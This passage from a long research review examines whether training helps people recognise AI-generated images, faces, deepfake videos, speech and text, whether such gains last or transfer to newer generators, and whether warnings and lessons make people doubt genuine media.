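The text lesson was a list of five tips, one for each kind of flaw in the classification by Kamali and colleagues. The annotated examples added to each tip a picture and a note on the picture's flaw, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. In the game, people had 30 seconds to click on the flaw in each of these pictures and earned ten points for each flaw they found. The feedback lesson had no tips. People judged five real and five AI-generated pictures and learned after each whether they were right. The last lesson was a paragraph about how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

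Everyone then judged 15 new pictures, ten of them AI-generated. Half of the AI-generated pictures had gone viral, and the rest came mainly from the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E 3. Two weeks later, participants judged another 15 pictures without another lesson. Half of the participants saw the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set was easier. The researchers didn't reveal the answers to the test pictures until after the second test.

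Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, using the same lessons and pictures. This time they registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows the share of AI-generated pictures that each group recognised. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained group.

| | First sample, straight after | First sample, two weeks later | Second sample, straight after | Second sample, two weeks later |
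|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61.3% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Text tips | 68.8%* | 68.1% | 79.8%* | 75.8% |
| Annotated examples | 74.3%* | 68.4% | 81.1%* | 77.5%* |
| Game | 65.7% | 61.5% | 77.7%* | 75.1% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 69.3% |

On the first day, the annotated examples raised recognition in the first sample by 13 points and the text tips by 7.5. The other three lessons made no significant difference. Two weeks later, 764 people took a second test. The examples group was now 4.9 points ahead of the untrained group, which was no longer a significant difference. The text group had hardly changed and was almost level with the examples group, so there was little sign that adding pictures to the tips still helped.

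The second test was too small to reliably detect a modest difference, so it doesn't settle whether the effects lasted, although Geissler and colleagues write in their discussion that they did not. The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed at least 155 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect, but an average of about 127 returned for the second test. A rough calculation from the spread of scores in the first session gives a 95% confidence interval for the 4.9-point gap that runs from about half a point worse than the untrained group to ten points better. If the examples group really was 4.9 points better, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five, partly because the researchers used a stricter significance test to allow for comparing five lessons.

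The same interval also falls entirely below the original 13-point gain, so people had probably lost some of the benefit. The first sample can't show whether they had kept any of it.

The results were more hopeful in the second sample. After two weeks, the examples group recognised 77.5% of AI-generated pictures and the untrained group 68.9%, a significant difference of 8.6 points. Geissler and colleagues suggest that the two samples may have contained different kinds of people. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the same underlying effect could produce gaps of both 4.9 and 8.6 points. A rough combination of the two samples gives a gap of about six points, with a plausible range of two to eleven, which is about half of the original gain in hits.

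The untrained groups help show how much these averages can move by chance, as does the feedback group in the second sample. That group recognised 69.2% of AI-generated pictures after its lesson and 74.9% two weeks later, with no further teaching in between. People may have thought about the practice pictures in the meantime, but the 5.7-point rise is more likely due to chance.

### Did skill last, or suspicion?

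The hit rates also don't measure how people judged real photographs. In the second sample, the examples group wrongly called 24.3% of them fake after two weeks, compared with 21.3% in the untrained group. That three-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the data are consistent with anything from about six points better than the untrained group to 12 points worse, so the test can't rule out that the training led people to call substantially more real photographs fake.

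By a rough calculation from the group averages, about 60% of the examples group's gain had gone after two weeks in both samples. The group's advantage in sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart, fell from 0.21 straight after the lesson to 0.08 two weeks later in the first sample, and from 0.39 to 0.16 in the second.

The examples group's added readiness to say "fake" changed less consistently. In the first sample, the group's criterion (c), which is lower when people are readier to say "fake", was 0.26 below the untrained group's after the lesson but only 0.09 below after two weeks. In the second sample, the difference hardly changed, from 0.20 to 0.18. On these figures, the lower criterion alone would account for about six of the 8.6 points by which the examples group was still ahead. The one statistically significant gain at two weeks may therefore owe more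 to a continued readiness to say "fake" than to a lasting improvement in telling real from fake. Each person judged only five real photographs per test, so this explanation is uncertain, but it is a reason to treat the gain with caution.

Evidence of a lasting effect on people's intentions to share pictures was no clearer. Immediately after the lesson, people in the first sample's examples group said they would share 6.3% of the AI-generated pictures they had recognised as such, compared with 14.7% in the untrained group. Two weeks later, the figures were 5.3% and 11.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. The second sample showed no such benefit at either time. The only significant difference in that sample was that, two weeks after reading about how image generators work, people were more willing than the untrained group to share pictures they had recognised as AI-generated.

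### A face training that still worked after 20 days

The main evidence that the effects of training can last comes from another team's programme, which Gray and colleagues cite and describe as having a large effect that lasts at least 20 days. Gray and colleagues did not retest the people they trained, and they say their own five-minute lesson cannot yet count as a lasting intervention.

That training, DISCERN-AI, teaches people which impressions of a face are misleading. The claim comes from a 2024 preprint by Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham, *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*. In two of its four experiments, participants completed either a shortened version of the training or an unrelated control task, then took one test straight away and another 20 days later. The control groups did worse than guessing, which is common with faces from StyleGAN2, the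 generator used here. The trained groups did better than guessing on both tests.

The design has several strengths. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, and the follow-up had a control group. According to the University of Southampton, the delayed test came as a surprise, so participants had no reason to prepare for it. The university's project outline also describes a plan to test people on new images after training and to vary which images appeared before and after it. If the team kept to this plan, people couldn't have done well just by remembering particular faces.

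How much of the benefit lasted is less clear. The preprint's abstract doesn't include an effect size for either test, and a move from below chance to above it could mean that accuracy rose from 45% to 55% or from 45% to 80%. Trained people could have lost half of their initial gain within 20 days and still been above chance.

The result is also hard to compare with the two-week tests, because scoring above chance was easier there. Even the untrained people in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues scored well above chance, since the pictures contained more obvious clues. The trained participants would easily have met DISCERN-AI's above-chance standard after two weeks, but in the first sample they did not do significantly better than people who had never had the lesson.

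Still, the effects of DISCERN-AI training might plausibly last longer than those of learning a list of flaws. To do better on StyleGAN2 faces, people mainly have to remember to distrust their instinct that a familiar, well-proportioned face is human. People looking at all kinds of pictures have to remember to check hands, lighting, lettering, shadows and clothing, and only some of these will matter in any one picture. The DISCERN-AI participants were also trained and tested on the same narrow kind of image. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving each kind of training to similar groups and retesting them after the same delay.

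Practice during the tests may also have helped. Trained participants took a test straight after the lesson, as did the people whom Geissler and colleagues retested, and applying what they had just learned could have fixed it in their memory. In ordinary life, someone who reads a list of tips may not try them out for weeks and could forget them sooner.

### Four weeks of conversations with a chatbot

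In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who discuss each picture with an AI system learn anything they can use without it. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain and analysed data from the 67 who completed three sessions, two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks.

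The participants judged news headlines paired with pictures, some real and some AI-generated. In each session, they first judged four pairs alone, then discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. At the end, they judged new pairs without the chatbot. The chatbot was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. The researchers had removed six of the original 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them, so it was unusually reliable on the rest.

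Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 points, partly because people deferred to it. People who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations. Finding out whether they learned anything requires testing them without the chatbot.

Rani and colleagues report in their abstract that unassisted performance on new items fell by 15.3% between week 0 and week 4. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a fall of 6.8 percentage points over the same period, which was not statistically significant. The two figures come from different parts of the session.

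The 6.8-point fall was measured at the start of the sessions, before people had any help that day. By then, they had spent two weeks without the chatbot, so this is the better measure of lasting skill. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the fall could be due to chance. In week 2, their accuracy was 3.4 points higher than at the beginning, which could also be due to chance.

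The headline decline was measured at the end of the sessions, just after people had stopped using the chatbot. Their accuracy on new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a highly significant fall. (This number matches one end of the interval above only by coincidence.) Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items stayed roughly level.

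Rani and colleagues suggest that people grew tired or came to depend on the chatbot during each session, and partly recovered before the next one. That explanation fits the smaller change at the start of sessions, but not the paper's conclusion that persuasive AI undermines long-term judgement. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether the chatbot caused even the short-term decline. People may have grown bored, or the fake items in later sessions may have been harder.

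Participants' sense of having learned something was a poor guide to whether they had. Average accuracy at the start of the sessions did not improve over the four weeks, yet the researchers classified 18 of the 67 participants as starting out sceptical and growing more confident in the AI. One wrote at first that it had taught them nothing, and later that it had taught them to compare several credible sources. Another participant admitted being "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the checking.

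In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbots asked guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fake items on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although these questions were associated with lower accuracy during the conversation. People may learn more by working out an answer than by being told it. But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so a correlation this weak could easily have arisen by chance.

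Rani and colleagues note that other researchers have found that conversations with a chatbot can durably weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The two findings are compatible, because someone can remain convinced that a particular claim is false without having learned how to judge new claims.

### Longer evidence from ordinary misinformation

Researchers have followed more people, sometimes for longer, in studies of false headlines and manipulative arguments. These studies are only indirect evidence here, because remembering to check a headline's source is different from remembering how to examine a picture.

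Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment*, tested tips modelled on a Facebook campaign. In the United States, reading the tips widened the gap in perceived accuracy between mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%. In India, the gap widened by 17.5% among highly educated online participants, but there was no measurable benefit in a mostly rural sample. These percentages are relative to the gap without the tips, so they are not gains in accuracy. The tips also lowered trust in mainstream headlines, though by less than in false ones.

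When the researchers questioned the American participants again several weeks later, the benefit was smaller but still measurable. Later papers have described the result both as lasting and as fading, and each description is partly right. Saying only that the effect was "still significant" leaves out how much it had weakened.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting more directly in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 participants on inoculation, the approach behind the game *Bad News*. Text and video lessons could still have an effect after a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. The researchers also tested boosters, which are short repeats or reminders given some time after the lesson. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the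 lesson strengthened its fading effects.

Tests can also act as boosters, which may be why *Bad News* players who took repeated tests stayed suspicious for longer than those who had a single follow-up. A booster could therefore, in principle, preserve suspicion rather than the ability to tell authentic media from fake.

| Source | Delay | People | Media | Result after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
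| Geissler and colleagues, first sample | 2 weeks | 764 at follow-up | AI-generated and real pictures | Annotated examples 4.9 points ahead on AI-generated pictures; may be chance |
| Geissler and colleagues, second sample | 2 weeks | 600 recruited | Same pictures | Annotated examples 8.6 points ahead; significant |
| *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* | 20 days | Two of four experiments, which had 661 people in all | StyleGAN2 and real faces | Trained people still above chance |
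| Rani and colleagues | Sessions at 0, 2 and 4 weeks | 67 | AI-generated and real news pictures with headlines | No improvement without help at the start of sessions |
| Guess and colleagues (indirect) | Several weeks | US participants | News headlines | Smaller but measurable benefit |
| Maertens and colleagues (indirect) | Up to a month or more | 11,759 in five experiments | Manipulative messages | Text and video could still work after a month; games faded faster |

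### Why a gain might fade

A lesson can lose its effect because people forget it or stop making the effort to use it, or because the signs it taught no longer appear in AI-generated pictures. These causes can occur together, but each needs a different reminder.

If the gains fade because people forget the content, they need to see it again. Someone may remember that AI has trouble with "something about reflections" without remembering what to compare. The success of the memory boosters supports this explanation for ordinary misinformation. Forgetting is usually fastest soon after learning, so a large loss in the first two weeks doesn't mean that the rest will disappear in the next two. Testing the same people at several delays would show how the gains decline, but would also give them extra practice. Assigning separate groups to return after one day, two weeks or three months would avoid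 that problem.

People may also lose the motivation to zoom in, even if they remember every sign. In that case, a reminder such as "look carefully before you decide" might restore the gain without repeating the lesson. Extra effort may explain part of the original benefit, since the people Gray and colleagues trained took longer over each face. If trained people answered as quickly as untrained people at a follow-up test, that would suggest the extra effort had worn off.

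General boredom is unlikely to explain the fading that Geissler and colleagues found, because the untrained group did about as well in the second session as in the first. But the people who had seen the annotated examples may have gone back to judging pictures at a glance. Because the researchers didn't ask participants to explain their choices, they can't tell this apart from forgetting. Maertens and colleagues propose that both memory and motivation matter, since a person has to remember a lesson and want to apply it.

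The pictures in that experiment came from the same collection, so outdated signs can't explain the loss over two weeks. Over months or years, they could matter more than forgetting. Gray and colleagues expect the benefits of teaching visible flaws to shrink as generators improve. In the Australian National University's account of the newer face training, Dawel says better AI is one reason lessons on flaws have already had limited success. If the signs had stopped working, repeating an old list of them would be useless or even harmful, because it would renew people's confidence in them.

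Researchers could separate these explanations by dividing trained people into four groups just before a follow-up test. One group would get no reminder, a second would only be asked to look carefully, a third would see the original signs again, and a fourth would see an updated list. Everyone would then judge pictures from both the old generator and a new one. If the request alone restored the gain, people had stopped making the effort. If they also needed to see the original signs, they had forgotten them. If the original signs helped with the old pictures but only the updated list helped with the new ones, the training was out of date.

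### What a booster would have to do

Geissler and colleagues suggest that repeated lessons might produce a stronger or more lasting benefit, but none of these experiments on AI-generated pictures included a booster lesson days or weeks after the first. Chen and colleagues gave a second lesson and found no further gain, but they gave it in the same session, before people had time to forget the first.

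A short quiz on new pictures, with feedback, would probably be a better booster than another look at the list. It would make people recall the signs and use them, and an organisation could replace the pictures as generators changed. The quiz should include plenty of real photographs, so that people also practise recognising them. To find out whether it worked, researchers would need to compare it with an unrelated quiz and test everyone some weeks later, without feedback.

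The timing of refreshers is mostly guesswork for now. If sensitivity really falls by more than half in two weeks, a yearly refresher would leave people with little benefit for most of the year. A newsroom or a railway control centre could run a ten-minute quiz every few weeks, but a public campaign can rarely reach the same people that often. Reminders beside each picture would reach them more easily, but people who needed one every time would not have kept the skill the lesson was meant to teach.

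## Do the gains carry over to newer AI models, other media and ordinary browsing?

Most of the experiments above told people to look for fakes and tested them on the kind of picture they had practised on, often from the same generator. Outside an experiment, a trained person may see a picture from a newer model, a fake video or voice message, or a fake in their feed when they aren't looking for one.

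### Newer AI models

Gray, Chen, Dawel and their colleagues trained people with faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 model. The analysts Kamali and colleagues trained saw pictures from generators in use in 2024. The newest generator in any of these training experiments is the one OpenAI offered through ChatGPT after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, and it was more than a year old by December 2026.

Guo and colleagues used that generator and four older ones. To design their lessons, they had annotators look for 18 kinds of flaw in 100 faces from each. StyleGAN3's faces showed 13 of the 18, but GPT-5's showed only five. The GPT-5 faces had no malformed teeth, mismatched earrings or ears that merged with the hair. More than half looked overly polished and idealised, a flaw the annotators didn't find in any face from the three GANs. Someone who had memorised StyleGAN's flaws would therefore check the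 teeth and earrings of a GPT-5 face and find nothing wrong. A different annotator labelled each generator's faces, so the annotators' habits may explain some of the difference, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels.

The table shows how accurately people judged single faces, real and generated together, before and after the general and specific lessons described earlier.

| Generator | General lesson, before → after | Specific lesson, before → after |
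|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The newer generators were easier to detect, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding that people recognise fewer images from recent models. The choice of pictures may explain this. The real photographs came from the collection used to train StyleGAN's face models, so StyleGAN's faces resemble them in framing and lighting. The Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces were generated from written descriptions and may have looked like a different kind of photograph. The researchers also didn't select the most convincing images, whereas someone trying to deceive people would. The table is therefore weak evidence that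 newer models are easier to detect in general, but it shows that a specific lesson can work on a 2025 model.

None of these experiments trained people on one image generator and then tested them on a later one. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they tested carryover from a newer generator to an older one. Their lessons used StyleGAN3 faces and also helped with StyleGAN2 faces. After the general lesson by Guo and colleagues, people who judged Stable Diffusion faces made more mistakes on the real photographs, perhaps because they were looking for signs of other generators.

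Guo and colleagues also retested 342 participants five months later, a much longer delay than in any of the follow-ups described earlier. Accuracy generally stayed close to its level straight after the lesson, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant decline. This is the most hopeful long-term result so far for AI-generated media, but each comparison involved only about 34 people, so the test could easily have missed a real decline. The largest fall, from 76.3% to 69.0%, was about half of what that group had gained. The largest rise was among people judging Stable Diffusion faces after the general lesson. Their accuracy had dropped from 88.0% to 79.8% after the lesson and was back up to 86.2% five months later, which suggests that the lesson's effect had worn off rather than lasted.

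The main follow-up test also reused pictures from the first session. People did similarly well on 20 new pictures, but the researchers hadn't matched these for difficulty. The study had no untrained group, so five more months of seeing AI images in daily life could explain some of the result. Each person's AI images all came from the generator they had seen before, so the follow-up can't show whether the skill works on newer models.

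The closest thing to such a test involves text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by a person or an AI model. Without training or feedback, the five who often used chatbots for writing or editing correctly identified 92.7% of the articles by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and mistook 3.3% of the human-written ones for AI. The other four did little better than guessing.

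The five then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival model that four of them had never used. They still caught 94% on average, though one, who relied heavily on a mental list of typical AI words, mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI. During the study OpenAI released o1-pro, a model with stronger reasoning. Four of the five still caught at least 90% of its articles, but the fifth relied too much on signs of informality and caught only 16.7%, down from 86.7% for GPT-4o. The group's majority vote was still right on 59 of the 60 articles in that test.

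A skill learned from older models can therefore carry over to a newer one, but a person who depends on one or two cues can lose it very quickly. These five people were also unusual, because the researchers had noticed that one heavy chatbot user did extremely well and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Such users practise continually, so their results don't show how long a single lesson would remain useful.

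### Do overall impressions outlast flaws?

Dawel and colleagues hope that averageness will remain a useful clue after visible flaws disappear. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* quotes Dawel as saying that the most advanced AI faces are given away "by what's too right". But by July 2026, the team had shown that its training worked only on StyleGAN faces.

A small study, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), offers some indirect support. The researchers took faces from Generated Photos, a website that sells customisable AI faces, matched each one to a real face on features such as age and eye colour, and removed the hair and background. The 54 participants rated the generated faces more attractive than the real ones, at 4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale, which fits the pattern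 in StyleGAN faces.

Participants also took a memory test, picking which of two faces they had seen earlier. They were right 65.5% of the time when both faces were generated, compared with 74.8% when both were real. Overall, they recognised generated faces more often than real ones, which seems to contradict the idea that AI faces are less memorable, but this came entirely from mixed pairs, where they leaned towards the generated face even when it was new to them. Generated faces therefore seem to feel familiar but be hard to tell apart, as expected of faces close to the average. The website may itself use a GAN, though, so this may not test a newer kind of generator.

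People may be able to recognize images from newer generators by a different overall impression. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 faces look polished, which is a quality of the whole picture but is not the same as looking average. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* provides similar evidence. Among phone users judging portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, those who said they looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher than otherwise similar people, and those who looked at texture scored 4.0 points higher. The participants chose their own methods, so looking for these cues may not have caused the higher scores.

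Averageness should be least useful as a clue when someone asks a generator to copy a particular person, because a good likeness keeps that person's unusual features. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* tested pictures of celebrities that ChatGPT had made from a photograph. Advice to consider the whole picture could therefore stay useful longer than lists of flaws, even though the particular impressions people learn to distrust still go out of date.

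### Video, speech and text

Reading a list of tips did almost nothing to help people detect deepfakes, videos in which AI had altered a person's face. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, randomly assigned 454 adults, most of them in Australia, to read ten tips or none. The tips came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described signs such as overly smooth cheeks and unnatural facial hair. Everyone then judged ten real clips and ten deepfakes, all ten seconds long and from a public research collection.

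People who were given the tips were right 61% of the time, compared with 60% for those who weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures rules out a benefit of more than about four percentage points. The tips didn't raise confidence either. Some participants had posted advice in the comments under the study's advertisements, so a few people in the untrained group may have read tips too.

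More active teaching may work better. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Tahir and colleagues in which seeing manipulated videos beforehand improved sensitivity. The experiment's teaching material used software that reveals which parts of a picture a detector relies on, according to *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023). But *Spotting fakes* (Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, 2025) describes improving people's detection of deepfakes as having "proven difficult".

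Mai and colleagues tested whether examples without explanations help people detect fake speech. They had 529 people judge recordings in English or Mandarin, half of them made with VITS, a speech generator that was already dated. Some participants first heard five clips labelled as fake, while the rest wrote about the uses of artificial speech. The researchers weighted each answer by confidence, so a right answer given with 88% confidence scored 0.88 and a wrong one scored 0.12. Hearing the examples raised the average score by 3.8 percentage points.

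That gain is statistically significant but small. When people heard one clip at a time, the area under the curve, which measures how well they tell real from fake, rose from about 0.74 to 0.76. Replaying the clips or taking longer didn't help, and without feedback people didn't improve over the 20 questions. Players of the audio game described earlier, who got feedback after every round, did improve.

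Feedback also produced the best result for text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, the Czech experiment described earlier, people who received feedback averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The AI-written texts came from GPT-4o. Without feedback, people were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain. Earlier attempts to teach people to recognise text from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, raised accuracy to only about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

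The Czech participants' accuracy did not clearly depend on how often they used AI, although the experts whom Russell and colleagues studied were all heavy users. The Czech texts were only about 100 words long, so they gave readers less evidence than a whole article would. The experts also worked with AI-written prose, which is different practice from asking a chatbot for recipes. Most people are far less accurate than these experts. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* could not tell human news from AI news for any of six models, including some small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

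None of these experiments trained people in one medium and tested them in another. There is reason to expect little transfer, because the useful clues differ. A lesson about skin and earrings would not help with a fake that is easiest to recognise by its sound. In *Is this real?*, people did no better than guessing on AI-generated faces in still pictures but could often recognise deepfake videos. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, untrained people correctly identified 83% of fake speeches by US presidents when an actor supplied the voice, but 72% when a computer did.

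Some habits might carry over between media, such as not relying on a single clue or comparing a suspicious item with a genuine one. To find out, researchers could train one group on pictures and another on speech, then test both groups and an untrained group on both media.

### When nobody is looking for fakes

Experiments that ask people to label media "real" or "AI" remove a large part of the difficulty, which is thinking to question the media in the first place. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without that cue. The study showed 1,093 adults in Britain five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips, while a second saw four genuine clips and a well-known, high-quality deepfake. Neither group was told beforehand that there might be fakes. The deepfake made no detectable difference to whether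 people later said they had noticed anything out of the ordinary: 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had.

A third group saw the same videos as the second after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and someone who chose one video at random would do almost as well. But the measure is strict, because it requires the right answer on all five videos. Someone who judged each video correctly 74% of the time would get all five right only about 22% of the time, if the judgements were independent. The warning may well have helped some people while leading others to suspect genuine clips.

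This study used one excellent deepfake of one actor, and nobody in it had any training, so it can't show whether a trained person would have noticed more. But it does show that test scores may be a poor guide to what people notice while browsing. If a lesson raises the hit rate by 13 points on pictures that people inspect, but they inspect only one in ten and the lesson doesn't help with pictures they only glance at, the gain across the whole feed would be 1.3 points.

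People detected significantly fewer fakes under realistic viewing conditions, according to a machine-written summary of *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023). In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, people on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, but they chose their own devices, so the screen may not explain the difference.

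Somoray and Miller point out that ordinary life also offers clues that experiments remove, such as who posted a video and whether its content is plausible, so a test with anonymous clips could underestimate what people can do. People can also get help from others, as on the Reddit forum studied in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), where users examine suspicious items together. But someone has to become suspicious first. Some people do so unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes Amazon reviewers who accused books of being AI-written, though nobody has established how many of those accusations were right.

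None of the training experiments described here combined the two kinds of study. To do so, researchers could train half of a large group, wait a few weeks, and then invite everyone to try what looks like an ordinary social media app. A small share of the posts would be AI-generated. The researchers would record what people zoomed in on, reported, looked up or shared, and mention fakes only at the end.

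### Older people, young adults and children

Older people are, on average, worse at recognising AI-generated portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 and found that accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over 40 years. Lower confidence and less exposure to AI statistically explained part of the decline on phones. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so the gap may reflect experience with technology as much as ageing. Few of the older participants used a computer.

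Training doesn't seem to close the age gap. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people aged 18 to 24 did best before the lesson, but gains afterwards weren't consistently related to age. This suggests that older people can learn as much from a lesson as younger ones. However, the participants came from Prolific, and older people who take online studies for money are probably more at ease with technology than most people their age.

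Tudor (2026), in *Can AI and Media Literacy Guidance Improve AI-Generated Content Detection?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85.75% to 94.25% after a lesson, but the 20 participants were AI models playing young adults. The result is therefore not evidence about people, and Tudor warns against treating the models as real young adults. None of these training experiments tested children, though schools are an obvious place to teach these skills.

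## Do these interventions make people doubt real media?

People who learn to look for fakes may also start to reject real pictures and videos, which can harm innocent people. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", according to *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022).

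Widespread suspicion could also help public figures who have something to hide, because they could dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

### Warnings that teach no skill

Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The warning gave no advice on spotting a fake. They showed 1,396 Americans an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, in the first of two online experiments in 2020. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of the same speech. In each group, half saw the warning just above the video.

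Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, using a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) for the deepfake and by 0.73 points (about 0.5 standard deviations) for the real video. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell the videos apart.

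The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made them 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

The deepfake in the first experiment was very hard to spot because the researchers had taken the actor's face from another recording and put it back on the same actor. Hardly any warning could have helped people detect it. The warnings made people less likely to believe real videos, and that result doesn't depend on how the deepfake was made. But the effect may not last, since people saw the warning and the video together and nobody tested them later. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that other ways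 of informing people, including training, may not have the same effect.

General advice about misinformation can also cause some doubt. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes and colleagues (2024) showed people two posts on an imitation of Facebook containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation. Each type of post had a standard and a redesigned version. About 2,000 people took part in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Everyone, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

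In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four versions lowered belief in true statements, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, but only the fact-checks lowered belief in false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant.

These drops in belief in true statements are small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation in the American sample. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared. A single post therefore seems unlikely to do lasting damage, though people who see such messages every week might react differently. Hoes argues that even a little extra doubt can do more harm than good in countries where reliable news is far more common than misinformation.

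### Do false claims of fakery work?

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain anything by calling a true story fake. Across five online experiments in 2021 and 2022, 15,287 American adults either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

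When people had read about the scandal, the version about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the version blaming opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. When people had seen the scandal on video, only one of four comparisons showed a benefit, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the version blaming opponents.

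That exception comes from an experiment in November 2022, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. Greater awareness may have made the claim more believable, but the later experiment also took place just after an election and used a different survey company. Convincing AI video has become much easier to make since then, so people may now be more likely to believe a false claim that real footage is fake than they were in these experiments.

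Politicians could lie successfully before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who called a story misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized, but the advantage over a plain denial could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from denying the story. In another experiment, they found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

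The experiments did not train anyone to spot AI-generated media, so they can't show whether training increases the liar's dividend. To find out, researchers could give half the participants a lesson, show everyone a real video of a politician's scandal, and then have the politician call it a deepfake. A lesson that only made people suspicious would probably help the politician, while one that taught them to recognise real footage might hurt the politician.

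### Tests with newer AI media

Just seeing realistic AI videos may make people doubt real ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants videos clearly identified as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched more videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt that the later ones were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement. They also felt less socially connected.

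These are self-reports from a small sample, but they suggest one way training could cause suspicion. A lesson usually shows people many AI-generated pictures in a short time, and that exposure might raise doubt whatever the lesson teaches. The results also mean that some people's trust may fall without any intervention, because AI videos fill their feeds. If a study compares people only before and after a lesson, researchers could mistake this decline for an effect of the lesson.

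*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compared written tips about AI-generated images with general media literacy tips and no tips. Geissler and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on such tips, write that the tips about AI-generated images helped people more but also made them worse at judging real images.

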